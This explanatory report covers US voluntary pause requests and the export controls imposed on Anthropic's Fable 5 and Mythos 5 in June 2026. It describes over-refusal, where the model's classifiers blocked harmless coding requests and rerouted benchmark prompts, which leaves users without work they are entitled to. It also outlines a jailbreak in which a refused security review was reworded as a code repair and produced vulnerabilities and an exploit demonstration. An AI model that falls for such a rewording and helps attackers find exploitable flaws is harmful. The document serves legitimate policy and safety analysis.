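# Voluntary pause requests for AI models and the compulsory orders that follow refusal

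## What is a voluntary pause request?

In a voluntary pause request, a government asks the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to delay the model, limit who can use it, or withdraw it. The developer can legally refuse. If it does, the government can drop the matter or impose a compulsory measure, which is a legally binding order, under any law, that restricts the model. The United States used both in June 2026. On 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, to take down its new model, Claude Fable 5. Hours later they imposed export controls (rules that require a government licence before an item goes abroad or to a foreign person), and the company shut the model off worldwide. Two weeks later, its rival OpenAI accepted a request to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model.

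The word "voluntary" describes only the legal form of the request. Officials may phrase it as a demand with a deadline, and the company may have good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic described a government call at 1 p.m. on 12 June that gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down. A legally binding letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic faced heavy pressure but no order during the four hours in between, so the call counts as a voluntary pause request. In HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), lawyers asked how voluntary any federal review of AI models can be now that the government has used export controls on a model.

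### Delay, staged release and withdrawal

In the mildest form, officials ask the developer to delay releasing a finished model while they examine it. No customer depends on the model yet, so the developer's losses are limited to time, some revenue and perhaps part of its lead over competitors.

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small approved group before releasing it to the public. The White House wanted OpenAI to do this. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold reported for CNN that OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners as a path toward a public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Under this arrangement, the developer can start earning money from the model, but officials have a say in who its customers are.

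Officials can also ask a developer to stop serving a single customer. Some weeks before Fable 5 came out, they asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, a more restricted model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said Anthropic did so quickly.

Withdrawing a model harms a developer most after release, because people are already using it. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available on 9 June, and the government's call came three days later. In its statement, Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone who could have used the model, since it had been out for only three days. Customers also lose work in progress. HSF Kramer noted that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the federal government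 over its lost access. HSF Kramer's lawyers wondered whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI tools that can disappear so abruptly.

The timing was also bad for Anthropic, which had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. A company that pulls a model it has just declared safe invites customers and investors to ask what else it got wrong. The length of a pause also matters. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July after a withdrawal of under three weeks, and an open-ended delay could cost a developer more.

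### Mythos and Fable 5

The June requests originated with a model that Anthropic had chosen to hold back. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared that such abilities would spread to attackers before defenders had repaired their systems. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it therefore gave the model to a dozen named organisations, including itself, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and asked them to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

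Anthropic designed Glasswing as a staged release, although it was in talks with US officials about the model from the start. The government later took a larger part, approving a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, that Anthropic had submitted. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, describe the longer list as one cause of the mistrust that preceded the June confrontation.

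On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which was available to everyone. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, and Anthropic lifted the ones on cybersecurity for Mythos 5.

### Jailbreaks and classifiers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, so only the safeguards keep ordinary Fable 5 users from Mythos 5's hacking ability. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, and intervene when either looks dangerous. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead of Fable 5. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than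 5% of sessions.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. How much it matters depends on what the developer has chosen to block. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin", and it made Fable 5's margin larger than that of any earlier model. If a user gets past the classifier but only obtains a harmless answer from within this margin, Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the kind that worries developers most, unlocks a wide range of them.

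Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to find flaws) and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress toward one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic conceded in its launch post that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that no AI model has ever avoided being jailbroken.

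This makes "fix the jailbreak" an ambiguous request. It can mean blocking one known technique, which Anthropic did within weeks by training a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, stops the technique in over 99% of cases. It can also mean building safeguards nobody can bypass, which no developer knows how to do. Press accounts in June gave this second meaning as the government's position. Officials and companies had no shared scale to settle the matter. The grades of jailbreak above are Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in a low grade for its own model, but it was right that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

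### From warning to order

No statute sets out how a pause request should proceed, but the June case followed a recognisable course and is a reasonable template for others.

The Fable 5 case began when Amazon's chief executive told senior officials that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got past some of the model's safeguards. Such a warning could just as well come from inside the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and examined Fable 5's safeguards. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. A request does not require a particular flaw. According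 to CNN, the White House approached OpenAI because of GPT-5.6's advanced capabilities, which both sides considered "on par" with those of Mythos.

Officials then contact the company. Which officials is less clear than one might expect:

- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and Albergotti credits him with part of the administration's harder line on AI.
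- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the response to Mythos, largely because of the danger that cyberattacks pose to the financial system.
- The Commerce Department administers export controls. Because CAISI also belongs to it, the same department tests models by agreement and can restrict them by order.

The White House made the request to OpenAI, and the Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic. Gold found that AI companies were confused about who was in charge.

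Officials then make their demand, often with a deadline. Anthropic had an hour and a half to fix the jailbreak or remove its models. The company can comply, refuse, or dispute the facts and keep talking, as Anthropic did when it argued that other public models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. If the answer does not satisfy the officials, an order may follow. In the cases of the telecommunications company and GPT-5.6, the developer agreed and no order followed.

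### Why ask first?

The simplest reason is that a phone call is quick and needs no legal drafting. Anthropic's fast response over the telecommunications company suggests that a modest request can take effect almost at once. But a determined government can also issue an order quickly. The binding letter of 12 June came less than four and a half hours after the 1 p.m. call.

Cooperation counts for more. An order can force a model offline, but the developer's engineers are the people who can repair it, and a request gives them less cause to resent the officials they must work with. (Anthropic did work closely with the government on its new classifier after the export controls, so an order does not make cooperation impossible.)

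The largest gain for the government may be legal, because it can ask for a pause without proving that it has the power to order one. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export control letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". When a company agrees to a request, no court examines whether the government could have compelled it, so officials can ask for more than the law would let them order.

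Despite these gains, a voluntary request risks delay while the model stays available. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that Friday trying and failing to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. Users kept their access until about 10 p.m., some nine hours after the call with the deadline. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials believed, anyone who knew of it could have used it during those hours. This risk arises mainly when officials ask a developer to withdraw a model that is already available. When they ask for a delay before release, the public cannot use the model during the talks, as long as the developer waits for the talks to end.

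### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the call to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order that was meant to make early contact between government and developers routine. He had declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, PBS reported. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* interprets the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

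The signed text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In Section 3, Trump directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to do two things within 60 days, in consultation with other offices. They were to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. They were also to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

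- ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation;
- give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

In the framework's text, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. Section 3 contains no separate waiting period before public release, although people often describe the 30 days as a review before that step. Of the forms of request above, the framework allows for a short delay and a staged release. It has no provision for withdrawing a model that is already out, or for what happens if the government's testers find something alarming near the end of the 30 days.

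Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it may serve as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Participation in the framework therefore stays optional, but the disclaimer covers only "this section", and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already hold by law. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted in the month of the signing that the disclaimer does not affect export controls, and that a model that officials designate for its advanced cyber capabilities is a strong candidate for such controls. A developer could thus decline the voluntary review without penalty under the order and still face a compulsory measure under another law.

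The 60 days ran until 1 August. The framework did not yet exist when officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 or when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 later in June. No published threshold made either model a covered frontier model, and neither developer had a set procedure for answering the government or contesting its evidence.

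## What happened before the US government restricted Fable 5?

The US government and Anthropic agree that on Friday 12 June 2026, officials asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 before restricting it by letter. They disagree about when the conversation started, what officials told Anthropic about the danger, and whether Anthropic refused to address it. Most accounts of the phone calls come from anonymous sources, nearly all of whom had a reason to make their own side look patient.

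### Did officials ask Anthropic to delay the launch?

The mistrust began in the weeks before the launch, when officials learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations beyond the list they had approved. Two anonymous White House officials said in The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* that Anthropic did not name the extra recipients for days, and that senior officials began to consider export controls to recover the technology. They said one recipient was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told the paper that Anthropic had not withheld a partner's name and had shared it with national security officials it worked with.

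In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House described the recipient more harshly, as an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan wrote that other news accounts suggested it was SK Telecom, and that SK denied there was any basis for linking it with China. Anthropic had already made the expansion public on 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, when it announced that it had added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*.

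The two sides also dispute whether officials threatened Anthropic at that point. The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, over the Mythos recipient. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company cut the recipient off without any such threat, and the person close to Anthropic cited by the Washington Post said the first threat came on Friday 12 June. The White House's account would mean that Anthropic already knew officials were willing to use export controls when it had to decide that Friday, rather than learning of the penalty for refusing the same day.

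Some officials wanted to go beyond threats. One told the Washington Post that people at the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the NSA had pushed for export controls, which others in the administration thought too drastic. Herrera and Nolan summarised the report as the NSA pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Their summary goes further than the version of the Post's story published in the Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, which gives no date for the push and does not describe the controls as an emergency measure. The Post places the push after the quarrel over the Mythos list and before Amazon's warning, so it probably began before 9 June. But the purpose seems to have been to take Mythos away from organisations that already had it, and the Post mentions no plan to stop Fable 5 from launching.

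Officials had considered and argued about controls before the launch but had not adopted them, so Gizmodo slightly overstates the Post's story in taking it to mean that the order against Fable 5 may already have been ready. Gizmodo also noted the Post's disclosure that it is owned by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. His ownership is a reason for some caution about the story's anonymous account, which attributes the order to Anthropic's earlier conduct as well as Amazon's warning.

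A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June, and that the government did not object. Anthropic later made a stronger claim to Axios, that it had the government's explicit approval to deploy the model. None of the officials in these reports confirms either claim. In its published statement of 12 June, Anthropic made a weaker claim, that it had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

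Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources as saying that the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order. An official told the Washington Post that the company then failed to comply with the order's voluntary testing regime. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because agencies had until 1 August to design the regime. Anthropic could have followed the order informally by giving officials up to 30 days with the model, but it launched Fable 5 only a week after the order was signed. Unless officials' access had started earlier, giving them the full 30 days would have delayed the launch, and none of the officials says that anyone asked for a delay.

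Axios' reports on the export controls contain no good evidence of a voluntary pause request for Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the outlet's first report, cites an official who said that the administration had tried without success to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" its latest models. This could describe a request made before the launch, but it more likely describes the calls of 12 June. The same official said that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed a jailbreak, and officials heard of that claim on 11 June, when Fable 5 was already public. In Axios' fuller account, an official described the failed effort as an attempt on Friday, 12 June, to get Anthropic to "pull" the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking also faulted the company for not moving to "pause access",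 so people on the government's side were using "pause" to mean taking down a model that was already out.

### Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite two sources familiar with Amazon, researchers at the company found a jailbreak within two days and promptly told Anthropic. In their account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

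Other sources make the warning sound less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reported that the five companies had found the workaround too. In its statement that Friday night, however, Anthropic said it believed the government had received one potential jailbreak. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

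The jailbreak may not have been the officials' only concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how officials had learned of it. The source may have been referring to the dispute over the South Korean company, which the press reported a little later. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. If both are right, Anthropic spent Friday answering only one of the government's concerns, and even a good argument about the jailbreak might not have prevented the restrictions.

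### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

Officials say the first contact came on Friday morning. One told Axios that hours of persuasion early that day had failed. Another told the Washington Post that the administration asked that morning for Anthropic's technical experts to come to Washington. The Post also reports that officials decided after Amazon's warning to ask President Trump to authorise export controls, but does not say at what time.

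According to Anthropic, the 1 p.m. call was the important one. A source at the company told Axios that officials cited only a "national security threat" as the reason for the 90-minute deadline, which covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan attribute the deadline to the Commerce Department. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the initial call included only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat.

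An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed its chief executive, Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

On the calls, Amodei spoke with senior administration officials, including Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which draws on Politico. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the model's safeguards as a whole. Politico's sources said the officials were not persuaded, because they felt Amazon's findings were proof enough of a national security problem. Nolan, citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei directly during one call that he was making a bad decision.

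The 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., and the models stayed online. Anthropic received the binding letter at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours later. The delay is consistent with the officials' claim that they wanted to avoid an order and kept talking, but it is equally consistent with the department needing that time to write the order.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence from his department. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite his legal authority, the laws governing exports of civilian technology with possible intelligence uses.

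The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. (US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export".) Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Just after midnight, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still running and that Anthropic was calling the affair a misunderstanding.

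### The two accounts of the calls

White House officials gave the sharpest version of the government's account, telling Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by IAPP. People close to Anthropic describe an ultimatum that arrived without warning or explanation. The table shows where the accounts differ.

| | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
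|---|---|---|
| When the talks began | An official told Axios that talks went on for hours early on Friday. | A source told Axios of a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline. Another told Nolan that the government had not previously communicated any national security threat. |
| What officials wanted | David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said publicly that they asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Nolan. | A source told Fox Business that they asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. |
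| What officials explained | Officials thought that Amazon's findings were proof, according to IAPP. | The first call had no details, a source told Fox Business. Anthropic said publicly that it had received only verbal evidence. |
| How Anthropic answered | A source told Axios that the company at first said it would do nothing because the issue was not real. | Sources told Axios and Fox Business that the company never refused to resolve the issue. |

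Hours of asking and a 90-minute deadline can both have happened, since more than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter. The main disagreement about timing is whether officials pleaded with Anthropic before 1 p.m., or opened with the deadline and pleaded only afterwards, if at all. I can find no public document that settles this, because neither Anthropic's two posts nor the reporting on Lutnick's letter covers the morning.

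The versions also differ on whether Anthropic could choose between fixing Fable 5 and withdrawing it. Sacks mentioned both options and no deadline, while Anthropic's sources mention only withdrawal, with a deadline. The choice would have meant little with a 90-minute limit, because Anthropic could not have finished a fix by 2:30 p.m. Its eventual fix, a retrained classifier, was ready only by the end of June. Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 while it worked on a fix, or promised to start on one at once. The source familiar with the government's thinking suggested to Axios that the order would "have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the model or pause access.

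The complaint about missing details is strongest for the first call. By the time Amodei was arguing with cabinet members, Anthropic knew which jailbreak they meant, and Amazon had already reported it to the company. That night, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. But it still had to infer some of this, because the government had given it nothing in writing about the jailbreak and Lutnick's letter did not explain the concern.

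Anthropic certainly did not take the models down until it had a binding order, and in that sense it refused a voluntary pause request. Its sources deny the narrower claim that it refused to fix the problem. The company may well have told officials that the jailbreak was minor and declined to withdraw the model, but still been willing to work on a fix. Officials who thought the danger was urgent could have understood that as a complete refusal. This explanation fits most of the testimony, but it is a guess about calls that the participants have described only in fragments.

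### What is on the record

Sacks is the main named source for the refusal. He is the administration's former AI czar and co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. On Saturday 13 June, he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the administration then issued the export control "reluctantly" and wanted Fable 5 back on general release once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He also denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

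Sacks published this account under his own name, but he did not claim to have been on the calls. *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026), a blog page, reproduces part of his post, in which he presents the account as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government. The post therefore gives the administration's case secondhand. Sacks had also publicly attacked Anthropic before, so he is not a neutral witness, though he may still be right.

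In its published statement, Anthropic gave the time of the letter, said the evidence had been verbal, and argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. This first-hand account omits the most disputed points, which are the 90-minute deadline and whether the company refused anything. Both the deadline and the denial of a refusal come from anonymous sources.

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026), he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

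Kessler's testimony fits the press accounts if Jassy's call prompted the evaluation and the evaluation prompted the order. The government would then have had about a day to assess Amazon's findings, unless it relied on work it had done before the launch. Kessler named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, but S&P Global's report includes nothing from him about what CAISI concluded before 12 June.

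### Eighteen days of export controls

Talks resumed almost at once. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed, Herrera and Nolan reported. Senior technical staff flew to Washington and arrived on Sunday night, which an official told the Washington Post was too slow for an emergency. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the staff had been meeting officials by video all weekend. Three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, were due to meet the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Axios reported that Anthropic also planned to meet the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. By Tuesday these talks had ended with the controls still in place.

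One difficulty was that officials had given several different conditions for lifting them:

- On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.
- Sacks wrote the next day that Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.
- An official told the Washington Post that Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos, as well as strengthen Fable 5 against jailbreaks.

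Anthropic could do nothing about the first of these, and the third revived the dispute from before the launch. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible, so the company might need to change its attitude instead.

By Thursday 18 June the company and the government were working on a deal, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The deal would restore both models and commit both sides to developing a way to judge which future jailbreaks posed a serious danger.

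The first concession came on Friday 26 June and covered only Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained under the original controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

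The product with more restricted access thus came back first, although it lacks the cybersecurity safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, because they could check a list of named organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He announced this on X, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He based the decision on a new BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

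### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick set out the government's terms in a letter of 30 June that Reuters saw. DW, citing Reuters, reported that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic also agreed to report the risks it found, disclose any malicious activity involving Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and work with the government on release protocols for its current and future models.

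The reference to Anthropic's future models seems to have been added in the four days after Lutnick's letter of 26 June. In that letter, as quoted by Axios, he recorded a commitment to work on protocols, standards and releases for the "Covered Models", his term for the models under the export controls.

Anthropic published its own version on the same day. Besides the new classifier, Anthropic made four commitments:

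- It will give designated officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that the officials can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds so that officials can test them independently. The government will also see its threat intelligence reports before publication.
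- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so not all of them resulted from the export controls. Even so, officials had asked on 12 June for one model to be fixed or withdrawn, and they gained a role in the release of later models.

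It is unclear how large a role officials would have in Anthropic's releases. Anthropic promised them access before release, but did not say how long they would have or promise to hold a model back if they objected. Reports of Lutnick's letter mention release protocols but do not describe them. The published terms do not establish whether Anthropic has already agreed to delay its next model if officials ask.

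Access to Mythos 5 is an example of how the arrangement works in the meantime. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of US organisations. Although it no longer needed a licence to serve its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, it said it was still coordinating with the government on their access.

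## Was the evidence strong enough to justify a pause?

The public evidence supports a short pause for officials and Anthropic to test how far the Fable 5 jailbreak went. It does not support an open-ended recall, because the published findings do not show that the jailbreak gave anyone abilities they could not get from other models. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, but they and Anthropic largely agreed on what Amazon's researchers had done. They disagreed on whether to compare it with what other models could do or with what Fable 5's safeguards should have stopped.

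### What Amazon found

The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the cybersecurity company Luta Security. Anthropic showed her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers reworded the task as a repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

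Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and denied that it was a bypass. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. He added that the jailbreak did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which was to find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help.

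Anthropic's description became less reassuring. On 12 June, it said that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This is the most worrying output on the public record, because a working demonstration helps an attacker more than a list of flaws does. "Previously known" is an odd description of flaws that the researchers had planted in new code. Fable 5 must have found those by analysing the code, since no public catalogue listed them.

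### What officials relied on

Besides Amazon's paper, White House officials had an assessment from the NSA. They asked the agency to help assess the vulnerabilities, and it said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). This is the government's best evidence, because the NSA has its own hacking experts and apparently knew the underlying model, Mythos, well. The Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

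However, the NSA had only about a day between Amazon's warning and the order, and people there had reportedly already wanted export controls on Mythos. The public also knows the agency's conclusion only through anonymous sources. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA repeated Amazon's steps or found a broader jailbreak. A broader jailbreak would be much stronger evidence for a recall.

At least five other companies also issued warnings, but Fox Business' sources said they had found the same workaround. If so, the companies confirmed that the workaround was easy to reproduce, but not that Fable 5 had five separate flaws. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That inference is fair, but it does not establish how much an adversary would gain.

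A report of actual misuse would matter more. Fortune (2026) summarised Albergotti's report on Chinese access as a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti described access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. Access to Mythos would be a problem with Anthropic's control over that model, which fixing Fable 5's safeguards would not solve. Neither account included evidence.

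Part of the officials' case was that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix problems seriously enough, as a senior official told Fox Business. That would be a reason to doubt that the company would fix a dangerous flaw promptly, but officials still needed to show that the flaw was dangerous.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's complaint that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak was about procedure, since the company had already read a report on the technique. Over the two weeks after the order, it tested whether weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's paper. Anthropic published these results:

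| What Fable 5 did | Weaker models that did the same |
|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerabilities | "Many" models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI |
| Produced one exploit demonstration | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

These figures come from the company and describe its own product. Kahn reported that about 100 cybersecurity professionals made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". However, Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore weak evidence about this jailbreak, though it is good evidence that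 many AI models can find software flaws.

Moussouris had read the paper, and she has relevant expertise. She serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic selected her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking objected that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", which is not a response to her technical argument.

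A more important limit of the comparison tests is that they covered only the code that Amazon happened to use, which contained known or planted flaws. Other models could match Fable 5 on that code, but the tests do not show what Fable 5 would have done with harder code. If the same rewording had led it to find complex vulnerabilities that no other model could find, the jailbreak would have been serious even though the examples in the paper were not. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but its published results support this only for the tasks in the paper. Officials had good reason to want the technique tested quickly on harder code.

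Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The verdict on the older safeguards matters more, because Amazon's researchers got past them. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail against one technique.

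### The new classifier

By Anthropic's count, its retrained classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the technique in Amazon's paper, but it may not block variations. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic said the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

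However, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's safeguards were causing problems even before the change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model at launch because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it passed prompts to Opus 4.8 100% of the time.

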